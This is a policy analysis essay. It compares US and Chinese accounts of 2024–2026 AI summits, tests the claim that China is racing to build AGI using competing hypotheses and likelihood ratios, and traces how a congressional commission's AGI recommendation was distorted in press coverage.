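Some press reports missed the difference between the two accounts. On 28 September, two days after the ministry's reply, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI super intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributed the claim to the White House. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two AI passages one after the other, so readers can compare the names, but it also said that the Chinese government had "confirmed" the arrangement.

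Later usage is the best evidence that China tolerates the American name for AI but has not adopted it. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the renaming. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an account of the Shenzhen meeting about seven weeks later, has Xi speaking of "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" only when paraphrasing Trump.

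The difference in names could matter even though both governments mean the same technology. The reporter's question used the literal translation, 超级智能. A Chinese official who took that name literally might expect a channel for "SI incidents" to cover only machines that exceed human ability, and see no reason to report an accident involving an ordinary model.

### Lima, Beijing and Shenzhen

The two governments' accounts matched most clearly after an earlier meeting, between Joe Biden and Xi in Lima in November 2024. Both governments announced that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Judged by the shared text, this was an agreement, but a narrow one. It covered the decision itself and not the warning systems that might inform it, and it included no way to check that either side complied.

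The two governments' accounts of the Beijing summit of May 2026 had much less in common. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named a purpose for talks on AI. China announced the talks in answer to a question at a press briefing on 19 May, some days after Trump had left. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue, but said only that the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance. The two accounts agreed only that officials would talk. In September the published purpose was still only to exchange views on risks and benefits, which leaves room for almost any subject either side wants to raise.

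Analysts who judged the Beijing summit immediately afterwards had little to compare. The host of a live discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the panel that the fact sheet was not out yet (CSIS (2026)). American officials also gave different accounts. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said on 14 May that chip export controls were "not a major topic of discussion", and Trump said the next day that the issue "didn't come up". Greer's phrase implies that somebody raised the issue. It therefore helps to compare a government's statements with one another before comparing them with the other side's.

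The gap with the most at stake between the two governments' accounts concerns the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later said that no major operation should start without a human involved.

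An armed drone that picks out a single tank by itself would be hard to reconcile with a promise of human control over "any" military operation, but a promise limited to "major" operations would probably not cover it. The Pentagon's own directive permits such weapons, so Washington more likely meant "major." Either version would go well beyond the Lima commitment, because it would extend human control from nuclear weapons to other military operations.

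Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own appeal, not a joint decision, and the same report does state an agreement explicitly elsewhere, where "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Xi had made much the same appeal in Washington on 24 September, and the eight points published two days later did not include it. The Shenzhen remark is therefore weak support for Bessent. The published texts show no agreement on military AI beyond what the two governments announced in 2024.

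### What a gap can mean

Two readouts may differ because the governments disagree, because a government was writing for its domestic audience, because both sides wanted ambiguity, or because the drafting was rushed. The texts alone rarely show the reason, but later evidence often does.

If the governments disagree, the difference between their accounts should persist. Each will keep its own wording in later texts, correct the other when asked, and act on its own version. If the difference disappears, it was probably something less than a disagreement. In May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit described a relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, noted that this phrase was absent from the Chinese readouts. An analyst could reasonably have recorded a disagreement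 then, but in September both governments published "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". China had accepted the two American words, and the added word, "respect", has long been a favourite in Chinese diplomacy.

Diao Daming of Renmin University gave Chinese listeners a different history on the state radio programme. He said that the new formulation was based on principles China had always upheld, and did not mention that two of its three terms had first appeared in an American text. He explained "respect" as respect for each other's social system, path of development and "core interests" (核心利益), a phrase that in Chinese usage includes the claim to Taiwan. Washington's agreement to the word does not commit it to that meaning. The two governments can therefore publish matching clauses but disagree about what they mean, and readers can see the disagreement only in the commentaries.

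Wording meant for a domestic audience usually appears in settings unrelated to the other country, and negotiators do not insist on it. "Super Intelligence" fits this description well. Trump ordered his own government to use the term, and the talks went ahead although China did not use it. Chinese writers also embellish for readers at home. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), calls the AI dialogue a "regularised platform" (常态化平台) and suggests subjects for it, from the limits of the technology's use to the handling of sudden dangers. The agreed list has one date and no subjects beyond risks and benefits. If the two sides later announce a regular schedule, the commentary will have been an early hint of it.

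When ambiguity is deliberate, both governments use the same vague word and avoid defining it. "Incident" may be such a word. If the two sides agree on a definition within a few months, that would suggest the negotiators had merely run out of time. If officials on both sides keep declining to define it, they probably prefer to decide case by case what they must report. Their later accounts of the negotiations would be the best evidence, but these may take years to appear.

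Haste is the easiest explanation for a discrepancy to recognise, because the discrepancy disappears once someone corrects the text. The phrase "trade council" stood for three hours before it was corrected. Remarks in live interviews are even more prone to error than quick translations, and Bessent seems to have been summarising from memory when he shifted from "any" to "major" within one sentence.

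That slip explains why the scope of Bessent's claim is unclear, but not why Xinhua did not mention it. Beijing may have rejected the commitment, or Xi may have accepted it in conversation and preferred not to publish a limit on the armed forces. Xi may also have spoken only of human control in general, and Bessent, who called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip, may have added the military application. Bessent's words "when it says that both sides agree" may refer to a written text. If one exists, publishing it would settle most of the question.

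Otherwise, the most useful evidence would be a direct answer from China's foreign or defence ministry on whether Xi agreed that humans must take part in military decisions. A plain "yes" would confirm Bessent's account, while a reply that China "respects" the American description would resemble its answer about "Super Intelligence" and should count against his account. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the commitment is real and both governments are willing to acknowledge it publicly, the word "military" should appear in both the Chinese and American accounts of that meeting.

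## Testing the claim that China is racing to build AGI

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting had several possible explanations, and the published texts could not show which was right. The claim that China is racing the United States to build AGI, which underlies the race narrative and has influenced American policy, raises the same problem on a larger scale. People who accept the claim and people who reject it mostly cite the same speeches and plans, so more quotations are unlikely to settle the argument. It is more useful to list the rival explanations and ask which evidence would be surprising under each.

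### Four explanations of what China is doing

Intelligence agencies have a method for testing claims like this, called the analysis of competing hypotheses, which former CIA officer Richards Heuer described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst draws a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then goes row by row, asking how well the evidence fits each explanation. Most people would instead work down one column, collecting support for the explanation they already favour. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them, however striking it is. Heuer advised analysts to prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it.

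Four explanations cover most of what specialists have proposed:

- **Crash programme:** the state directs and pays for an all-out effort to build AGI as soon as possible, as the United States did for the atomic bomb.
- **Private race:** leading companies are trying to reach AGI quickly, and the state lets them but makes no deliberate effort of its own.
- **Diffusion first:** the state and most companies want to spread today's AI through the economy, and talk of AGI is mostly marketing.
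- **Hedge:** the state puts diffusion first but deliberately pays for enough AGI research to be able to speed up later, whether or not companies are racing.

The explanations differ mainly in how much the state does to advance AGI. It does as much as it can in a crash programme, a limited amount in a hedge, and nothing deliberate in the other two.

### How much one piece of evidence should count

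A likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its alternatives. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change anyone's mind. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China has a crash programme. In 100 such cases, China would have a programme in 20 and no programme in 80. Xi then gives a speech about leading the world in AI. The analyst thinks he would be 90 percent likely to give such a speech if China had a crash programme and 80 percent likely if it didn't, because leaders of most large countries say such things. Xi would therefore give the speech in 18 of the 20 cases with a programme and 64 of the 80 without one. The chance of a crash programme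 is now 18 in 82, or about 22 percent.

If the analyst instead found a funded, dedicated AGI programme, the chance of a crash programme would rise to 60 percent. The analyst puts the probability of this finding at 0.6 with a crash programme and 0.1 without one. The finding would therefore occur in 12 of the 20 cases with a crash programme and 8 of the 80 without, so 12 of the 20 cases where it occurs would involve a crash programme.

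| Evidence (invented numbers) | If there is a crash programme | If there is not | Likelihood ratio | 20 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech about leading in AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 22 percent |
| Analysts find a dedicated programme | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 60 percent |
| Analysts search and find none | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 percent |

Finding no sign of a programme is also evidence, as the last row shows, but it is weaker if China could hide one well. If analysts would detect an existing programme only 20 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the estimated chance that one exists from 20 percent to just 18 percent.

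Repetition can also mislead an analyst. Chinese officials copy Xi's phrases, so once he has given a speech, nine more like it are likely whether or not China has a crash programme. All ten together therefore deserve little more weight than the first. Counting each as separate evidence would wrongly raise a 20 percent estimate that the programme exists to about 45 percent.

### Two readings of the same documents in 2025

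In the autumn of 2025, specialists drew opposite conclusions from much the same evidence within three weeks. On 14 September, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) that the race narrative was powerful but misleading. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and saw current AI as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. They also wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that there was no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. In their account, the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of a Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home.

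On 1 October the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published the opposite view. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that Beijing sees AGI research and the adoption of AI across the economy as two parts of its strategy that support each other. Adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, and research brings control of the technology. On this view, the adoption of AI in factories doesn't show that Beijing is indifferent to AGI, because adoption is only half of the strategy.

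Johnson's best evidence comes from institutions. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with support from the city government and two national ministries. Its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with core human mental abilities. In 2024 the software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a centre for AGI software. In April 2025 Shanghai invited proposals in five branches of AGI research, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

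Other items in the article have likelihood ratios much closer to 1. Johnson quotes Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, which Xi might have said under any of the four explanations. Chan notes in his newsletter High Capacity that Xi did not mention AGI at that session. Johnson nevertheless calls the session a tacit endorsement of AGI, and says Xi's 2018 speech on AI presupposed such ambitions without using the term. If mentioning AGI and not mentioning it both count as evidence for the same conclusion, neither can be strong evidence.

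Some of the local programmes may also have been about general-purpose AI rather than AGI. In Inner Mongolia, more than 120 enterprises entered a contest for *applications* of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either, and the organisers opened a centre for combining AI with industry at the same event. Johnson takes a June 2025 industry ministry meeting about "general large models" as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy, but nine months later the 15th Five-Year Plan treated such models and AGI as separate subjects.

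CSET's research supports Johnson's view that Beijing had not given up on AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that China's leading state-funded institutes were exploring routes to AGI other than large language models, especially by having AI learn from its surroundings. Later that year, *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) described a nationwide move towards AI in robots, drones and vehicles as a path to AGI. Neither study could provide the cost of this work. Hannas collected Chinese funding plans for 2024 and 2025, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that total state spending on these alternative routes was difficult to determine.

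The missing figure matters because a government that was only hedging would also pay for a few institutes. The existence of the state-backed institutes therefore helps distinguish a crash programme from diffusion first, but barely from a hedge. To rule out a hedge, an analyst would need evidence of spending too large for a precaution. Without that evidence, an analyst could still put the institutes into the invented example's calculation and get 60 percent, because they look like its "funded, dedicated AGI programme".

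### What changed in 2026

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 called for exploring pathways towards AGI, which weakened the argument that official silence on AGI shows China is not racing to build it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were right in September 2025 that Beijing had set no national target for AGI, and the plan did not set one either. Qian's reassessment for ChinaTalk, written after the plan appeared, suggests that China is hedging more than racing, although it is sometimes cited as support for a race. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary. Qian also quotes two influential sceptics. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, thinks delivering AI to everyone matters more than pursuing AGI, and Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has made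 a similar argument.

According to Qian, pressure for AGI comes mainly from scientists, who present their research in the language of official programmes. State-backed laboratories have justified work on AGI by interpreting the "AI+" initiative creatively. This complicates the hedging explanation, which assumes that somebody in Beijing chose to keep the option open. AGI research might be getting money because scientists write good applications, without any decision by senior officials. For now, both explanations would produce the same visible results, but the results would differ once scientists asked for much more money and a senior official had to choose.

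Kyle Chan held the same view after the plan, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives on 16 April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI but wanted to use AI to improve many industries and services (Chan 2026). His *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, describes races to make models more efficient, to get more people using them and to put AI into physical products. The "Manhattan Project-like program" he identifies in China is meant to make the country self-sufficient in semiconductors. Domestic firms supplied 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90 percent before 2023.

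The semiconductor effort is a useful comparison because it shows what Beijing does when it is determined. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially in semiconductors, but it calls only for exploration of AGI. Outsiders can see much of the chip effort, including the companies involved and their production goals. A crash programme for AGI would presumably leave similar traces, though it would be easier to hide because a training run can share a building with ordinary cloud computing.

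Chinese companies became more open about their ambitions in 2026. Chan had treated DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions in an industry that seldom discussed AGI. In January, Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) held a summit called AGI-Next. The speakers included Zhipu's founder, the chief executive of Moonshot AI, and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

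Such statements are weak evidence because they commit the speaker to little. When Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and superintelligence the ultimate goal, Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, thought he sincerely believed it. ChinaTalk's editor also found him sincere, but thought the rise in Alibaba's share price was probably a bigger reason for the statement. Conduct is better evidence, but also ambiguous. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Automating coding may be a step towards AGI, but any software company has reason to do it just to save labour.

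The party's language about AI's dangers also changed. On 15 September, the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) said that China had rejected American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering". Nine days later, VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) told American readers that China does not worry much about rogue AI. On 16 November, *Qiushi* published an article by Qing Yuan (青原) warning that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean only a "burst" of intelligence.

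The warning is weak evidence against diffusion first, because an editor who thought AGI was an American fantasy would probably have cut it. The evidence is weak because the warning is only one sentence in a long article about global governance, and the journal is more often used to explain policy than to make it. The warning does not help to decide between a crash programme and a hedge, because fear of such machines can lead a government either to hold back or to try to build them first.

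### Sorting the evidence

The table sorts the main evidence as of the end of November 2026. When two kinds of evidence under one heading point in different directions, each has its own row.

| Evidence | Crash programme | Private race | Diffusion first | Hedge | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' words: calls to lead in AI | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| Leaders' words: a plan to "explore" AGI | Against | Weakly against | Weakly against | Fits | Yes |
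| State funding: AGI institutes, but no known giant project | Against | Against | Against | Fits | Yes, if the institutes really work on AGI |
| Computing power: much less than American companies have | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| Computing power: Beijing limits purchases of Nvidia chips | Against | Weakly against | Fits | Fits | Yes |
| Laboratories' stated aims: several name AGI | Fits | Fits | Against | Fits | Only from diffusion first |
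| Open release of the best models | Against | Weakly against | Fits | Fits | Yes |
| Reported talks on limiting model exports | Fits | Weakly against | Fits | Fits | Barely |
| Gap to American models: a few months | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |

Computing power appears twice because an analyst can easily mistake a shortage for a choice. In April 2026, by Chan's figures, Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in that year alone. American controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best chips, and they have less capital, so the difference reflects these limits and is not evidence that China has chosen not to race.

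Beijing's handling of the chips it could buy is much more informative. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably have bought every chip on offer. One that expected a race lasting decades might still refuse them to avoid depending on an adversary for supplies. The limits are therefore strong evidence against a short race to AGI, but weaker evidence against a long one.

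Open release is harder to reconcile with a crash programme to build AGI. The United States kept the design of the atomic bomb secret, whereas Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all publish the weights of their leading models, as Zhou Li points out in a Chinese commentary of September 2026. Open release also has a competitive purpose. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on the sharing site Hugging Face by March. A company that is behind can gain from giving its model away, but it would be odd for the state to permit this if it thought the next model might decide the contest.

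That is why the July 2026 reports attracted so much attention. Potkin (2026), in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, reported for Reuters that officials had spent a month discussing limits on overseas access with leading companies. Nusca (2026) summarized the story in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* and wrote that the talks covered both open and closed models, including some not yet released.

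A state might keep its models at home because it had a crash programme or because it feared what foreigners might do with them. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing had seen Washington working with American companies to control the release of dangerous tools and wanted a similar power. DeepSeek still published the weights of its V4 Pro in August, so if Beijing had decided on secrecy in July, the decision had not yet taken effect at one of the laboratories where it would matter most.

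The gap between Chinese and American models gets the most press attention but is the least useful evidence for this question. In September, VandeHei put it at about half a year but conceded that nobody can measure it reliably. On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Estimates also depend on the test. Zhou cites a cybersecurity test on which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5, but in October the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

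Whichever figure is right, it measures capability, which doesn't show whether China is racing to build AGI. A crash programme could be behind because it lacks chips, and companies with no interest in AGI could stay close by making their models more efficient or by copying better ones. American laboratories accuse several Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of the Chinese laboratories' progress.

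On this evidence, a crash programme is the least likely of the four explanations, and an analyst who initially gave it a 20 percent chance should now put it well below that. The case that China is putting diffusion first was good in 2025 but has weakened since the plan. Hedging best describes the state's conduct, and several of the companies appear to be racing within limits the state sets.

No evidence in the table counts against the hedging explanation, but that is a reason for suspicion, because an explanation in which the state does a bit of everything will fit almost any evidence. Heuer's rule of choosing the explanation with the least evidence against it favours vague explanations over specific ones that evidence could contradict. CSET offers some independent support for the hedging explanation. It accepts that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but insists that China has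 "by no means de-emphasized" AGI. This does not establish whether the combination is deliberate.

### Whether the method works

Intelligence agencies taught Heuer's method for years before anyone tested it properly, and the test results have been disappointing. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner, Adelman and colleagues asked people to work out why a gun turret had exploded on the battleship USS Iowa. Participants gave too much weight to evidence for the explanation they already favoured. The method reduced this bias, but only among people with no professional intelligence experience.

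Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, tested 50 analysts, half of whom had just been trained in the method. The analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes, given how common various traits were in each. The correct answers could be calculated, so the researchers could measure error directly. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final estimates were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained group. In a 2019 paper based on the analysts' written workings, the team reported that the trained group had skipped some of the steps and that the method might have made judgments less consistent.

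*Coherence of Probability Judgments from Uncertain Evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested the method on 227 people using evidence from sources of varying reliability, because real intelligence is less tidy than a table of traits. The method again brought no advantage. Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment found that the method did not significantly reduce either confirmation bias or the effect of the order of the evidence on people's conclusions.

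The results are probably poor partly because the basic table records whether a piece of evidence fits an explanation but not how strongly. An analyst who counts marks will give a vague speech the same weight as a large secret budget. Likelihood ratios correct this in principle, but precise ratios for Chinese politics may only be guesses.

The experiments gave people short tasks and a fixed list of possible answers, whereas analysts of Chinese AI often go wrong because they never consider that China might be hedging. No experiment has shown that the table helps with this problem, but it is an easy way to make people write down the alternatives.

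Mandel and colleagues cut the average error by 61 percent by first adjusting each analyst's estimates so that the probabilities added up to 100 percent, and then averaging the estimates of several analysts. An agency could do the same with the four explanations, since only one of them can be true at a time. The analysts should give their figures separately, before discussing the question.

### What would settle it

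The strongest evidence for or against a crash programme to build AGI would be how Beijing allocates its scarce chips. If officials took chips from online shopping and chatbots and pooled them at one or two laboratories to train a single model, that would be hard to explain without a crash programme. If laboratories still had to compete with factories and hospitals for computing power, that would be evidence against one. An import policy that let a few chosen laboratories buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted, while restricting everyone else to domestic ones, would also suggest a crash programme.

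Outsiders should also be able to see the result of the Five-Year Plan's feasibility studies for very large computing clusters. A decision to build would not prove much by itself, since cloud companies need large clusters too. A central document that named an agency, a budget and a deadline for AGI would be much stronger evidence, because the plan for AGI would then meet tests that even the "AI+" programme has not fully met.

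To tell a hedge from a diffusion-first strategy, analysts could watch what happens to the AGI institutes when money is short. A government that is hedging will protect them, while one that funds them out of habit will let them shrink or turn them towards commercial work. If a speech to party members or an instruction to a ministry showed that a senior official had chosen to keep the AGI option open, that would show the hedge was deliberate.

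Secrecy will be difficult to interpret. If Chinese laboratories stop publishing their models' weights, it may only be because the companies want to charge for them or because regulators fear misuse, but many Americans will take it as proof of a race. A Chinese model that beats every American one would also be weak evidence of Beijing's plans, though it might change them. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst whom Qian quotes, thinks China does not seem convinced of AGI's importance, but he worries that if it becomes convinced late, it will have to spend more to catch up and the outcome could be dangerous. So even if China was hedging in November 2026, that could change within months.

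## Getting an assessment to policymakers without distortion

An analyst who judges a Chinese crash programme unlikely still has to get that judgement to people who can act on it. Most of them will hear it second-hand, through a summary, a briefing or a news story, and its meaning can change with each retelling. One American case is easy to follow because the evidence, the recommendation, the commissioners' remarks and the press coverage are all public.

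### The commission's proposal

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. USCC's annual *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which the 12 commissioners submitted on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress should set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The commissioners wanted multiyear federal contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a Pentagon rating that would give the project national priority with suppliers.

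For the report, the commissioners held six public hearings, heard 59 witnesses, received classified briefings and approved the text unanimously. This work covered all the report's topics, including Taiwan, Hong Kong and unsafe consumer goods. Only one hearing, on 1 February 2024, was mainly about AI and other emerging technologies. Commissioner Jacob Helberg co-chaired it, and CSET's testimony that day concerned investment, the institutions behind commercial AI, and governance. The idea of an AGI project came from another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, a former Senate adviser, who told Axios (2025) that he had put it "on the table".

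As evidence of China's aims, the commission's technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), cites the State Council's 2017 plan, the "AI+" initiative, more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014 and a target to raise national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. It also mentions Project 596, which gave China an atomic bomb in 1964. That precedent shows Beijing can run a crash programme, but not that it is running one for AGI. The evidence supports the claim that China wants to lead in AI, but we would be at least as likely to see it if Beijing mainly wanted AI in its factories. The commissioners also found the United States ahead in most of what AI depends on, including advanced chips, cloud computing and models.

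Helberg supplied the missing claim about intentions in an interview with Reuters, saying "China is racing towards AGI." He advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces, and later became an under secretary of state.

Other outlets changed the story further. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* describes Helberg as pointing to China's "rapid advancements in AGI". The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* attributes the idea to Congress in its headline, but correctly attributes it to a commission in its first sentence.

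| Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | China to be the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030 | |
| Commission's chapter | China wants to lead in AI and "leapfrog" the United States militarily | The aim becomes partly military |
| Commission's recommendation | The United States should race to AGI | AGI appears, as an American aim |
| Helberg to Reuters | "China is racing towards AGI" | AGI becomes a Chinese aim |
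| Digital Watch | China's "rapid advancements in AGI" | An intention becomes an achievement |
| The Decoder, headline | "US Congress pushes" for the programme | Advice becomes the legislature's position |

The assessment could be distorted without anyone in this chain having to lie. The most important change came between the report and the interview, and a commissioner made it, not a journalist.

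### Lovely's criticism and the replies

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, objected in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* on the day the report was published. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. None supported Helberg's claim, and Helberg did not reply to a request for comment. Lovely also listed technical mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The definition of AGI was a more serious problem. The commissioners wrote that AGI would be "as good as or better than" people and would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that only equalled people would meet the first condition but not the second, so Congress could not have known when the project had succeeded.

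The longest reply, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, took the criticism further, relaying the impressions of Steve Hsu, an American physicist who had met investors, researchers and officials in China. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race. Nobody wanted to propose spending a billion dollars on a single training run without explicit backing from the top leadership, and people expected China to catch up cheaply a few years after any American breakthrough. Gwern also asked what Washington would do with a lead of a year or two, since its success would show every other government that AGI was possible. Hsu's account is second-hand and predates DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, but it came from people in the industry.

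Some readers who also doubted that China was racing thought Lovely had argued the point badly. They pointed out that a plan from 2017 is poor evidence of what Beijing privately wanted in 2024, and that a commission can mix up product names and still be right that AGI would matter. Lovely answered that the commission's failure to find evidence of a race was fairly convincing evidence against one.

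The strength of that answer depends on how hard the commissioners looked. They had classified briefings and put some of what they learned in an annex that the public cannot read. But Kuiken told Axios that the country shouldn't wait for its intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than expected. He would hardly have needed this argument if the agencies had already found a Chinese AGI programme, so the proposal probably didn't rest on a secret finding. The commissioners may also have made it without searching for such a programme, in which case the lack of any mention of one in the report is only modest evidence that none existed.

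The commission does check its claims. Leland Miller, another commissioner, says in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that staff commonly tell the commissioners when the evidence will not support a statement. This check works on findings, but it can easily miss a recommendation, which contains no fact to footnote, and it cannot stop a commissioner from making stronger claims in an interview.

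The commission's priorities soon changed. A year later, its list of recommendations began with a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. In the March 2026 staff paper, Luong repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but was more concerned with data from Chinese factories, which could give China an advantage even if American controls on training chips succeeded.

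### The reaction in China

There is little public evidence of how Chinese officials took the commission's proposal. The best-documented reaction is to a later and more authoritative text, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that its opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark doesn't prove much, but it suggests that the race narrative can weaken the people in Beijing whom Washington would most like to see win the argument, an effect Americans seldom consider.

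Critics of the proposal feared that it would provoke the Chinese race it was meant to answer. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 would have been a natural place for Beijing to announce such a response, but the planners proposed only to explore pathways to AGI. Beijing may still have responded in secret, or may respond later.

### Companies and the race narrative

Helberg's claim was at least seven years old when he made it. According to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

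This story appears in Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is based on *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues. The paper traces the race narrative through advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and companies' submissions to the government, and compares it with the policies, contracts and appointments of the same years.

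One account dates American fears of losing an AI race to the publication of China's 2017 AI plan. Technology companies soon used those fears to argue against regulation. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that American limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Military suppliers used the same fears to ask for more spending. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

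Under President Biden, the narrative came to focus on AGI. Several officials believed that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage, so they tried to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. Some of Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is close. For David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips abroad. Companies were similarly divided. Anthropic favoured strict controls and Nvidia opposed them.

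The narrative has been used most consistently to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead. One of its examples is OpenAI's advice to the White House in March 2025, which warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The 2030 date matches the one in China's 2017 plan, which set a goal for an industry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has found the same argument in American debates about competition law and data privacy.

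### The case for prudence

The two countries do compete for chips, customers and military advantage, even if companies have gained by talking about the competition. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) treats the AI race as the defining contest between them. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, doubts that the race drives most American policy, but in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) he argues that the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States.

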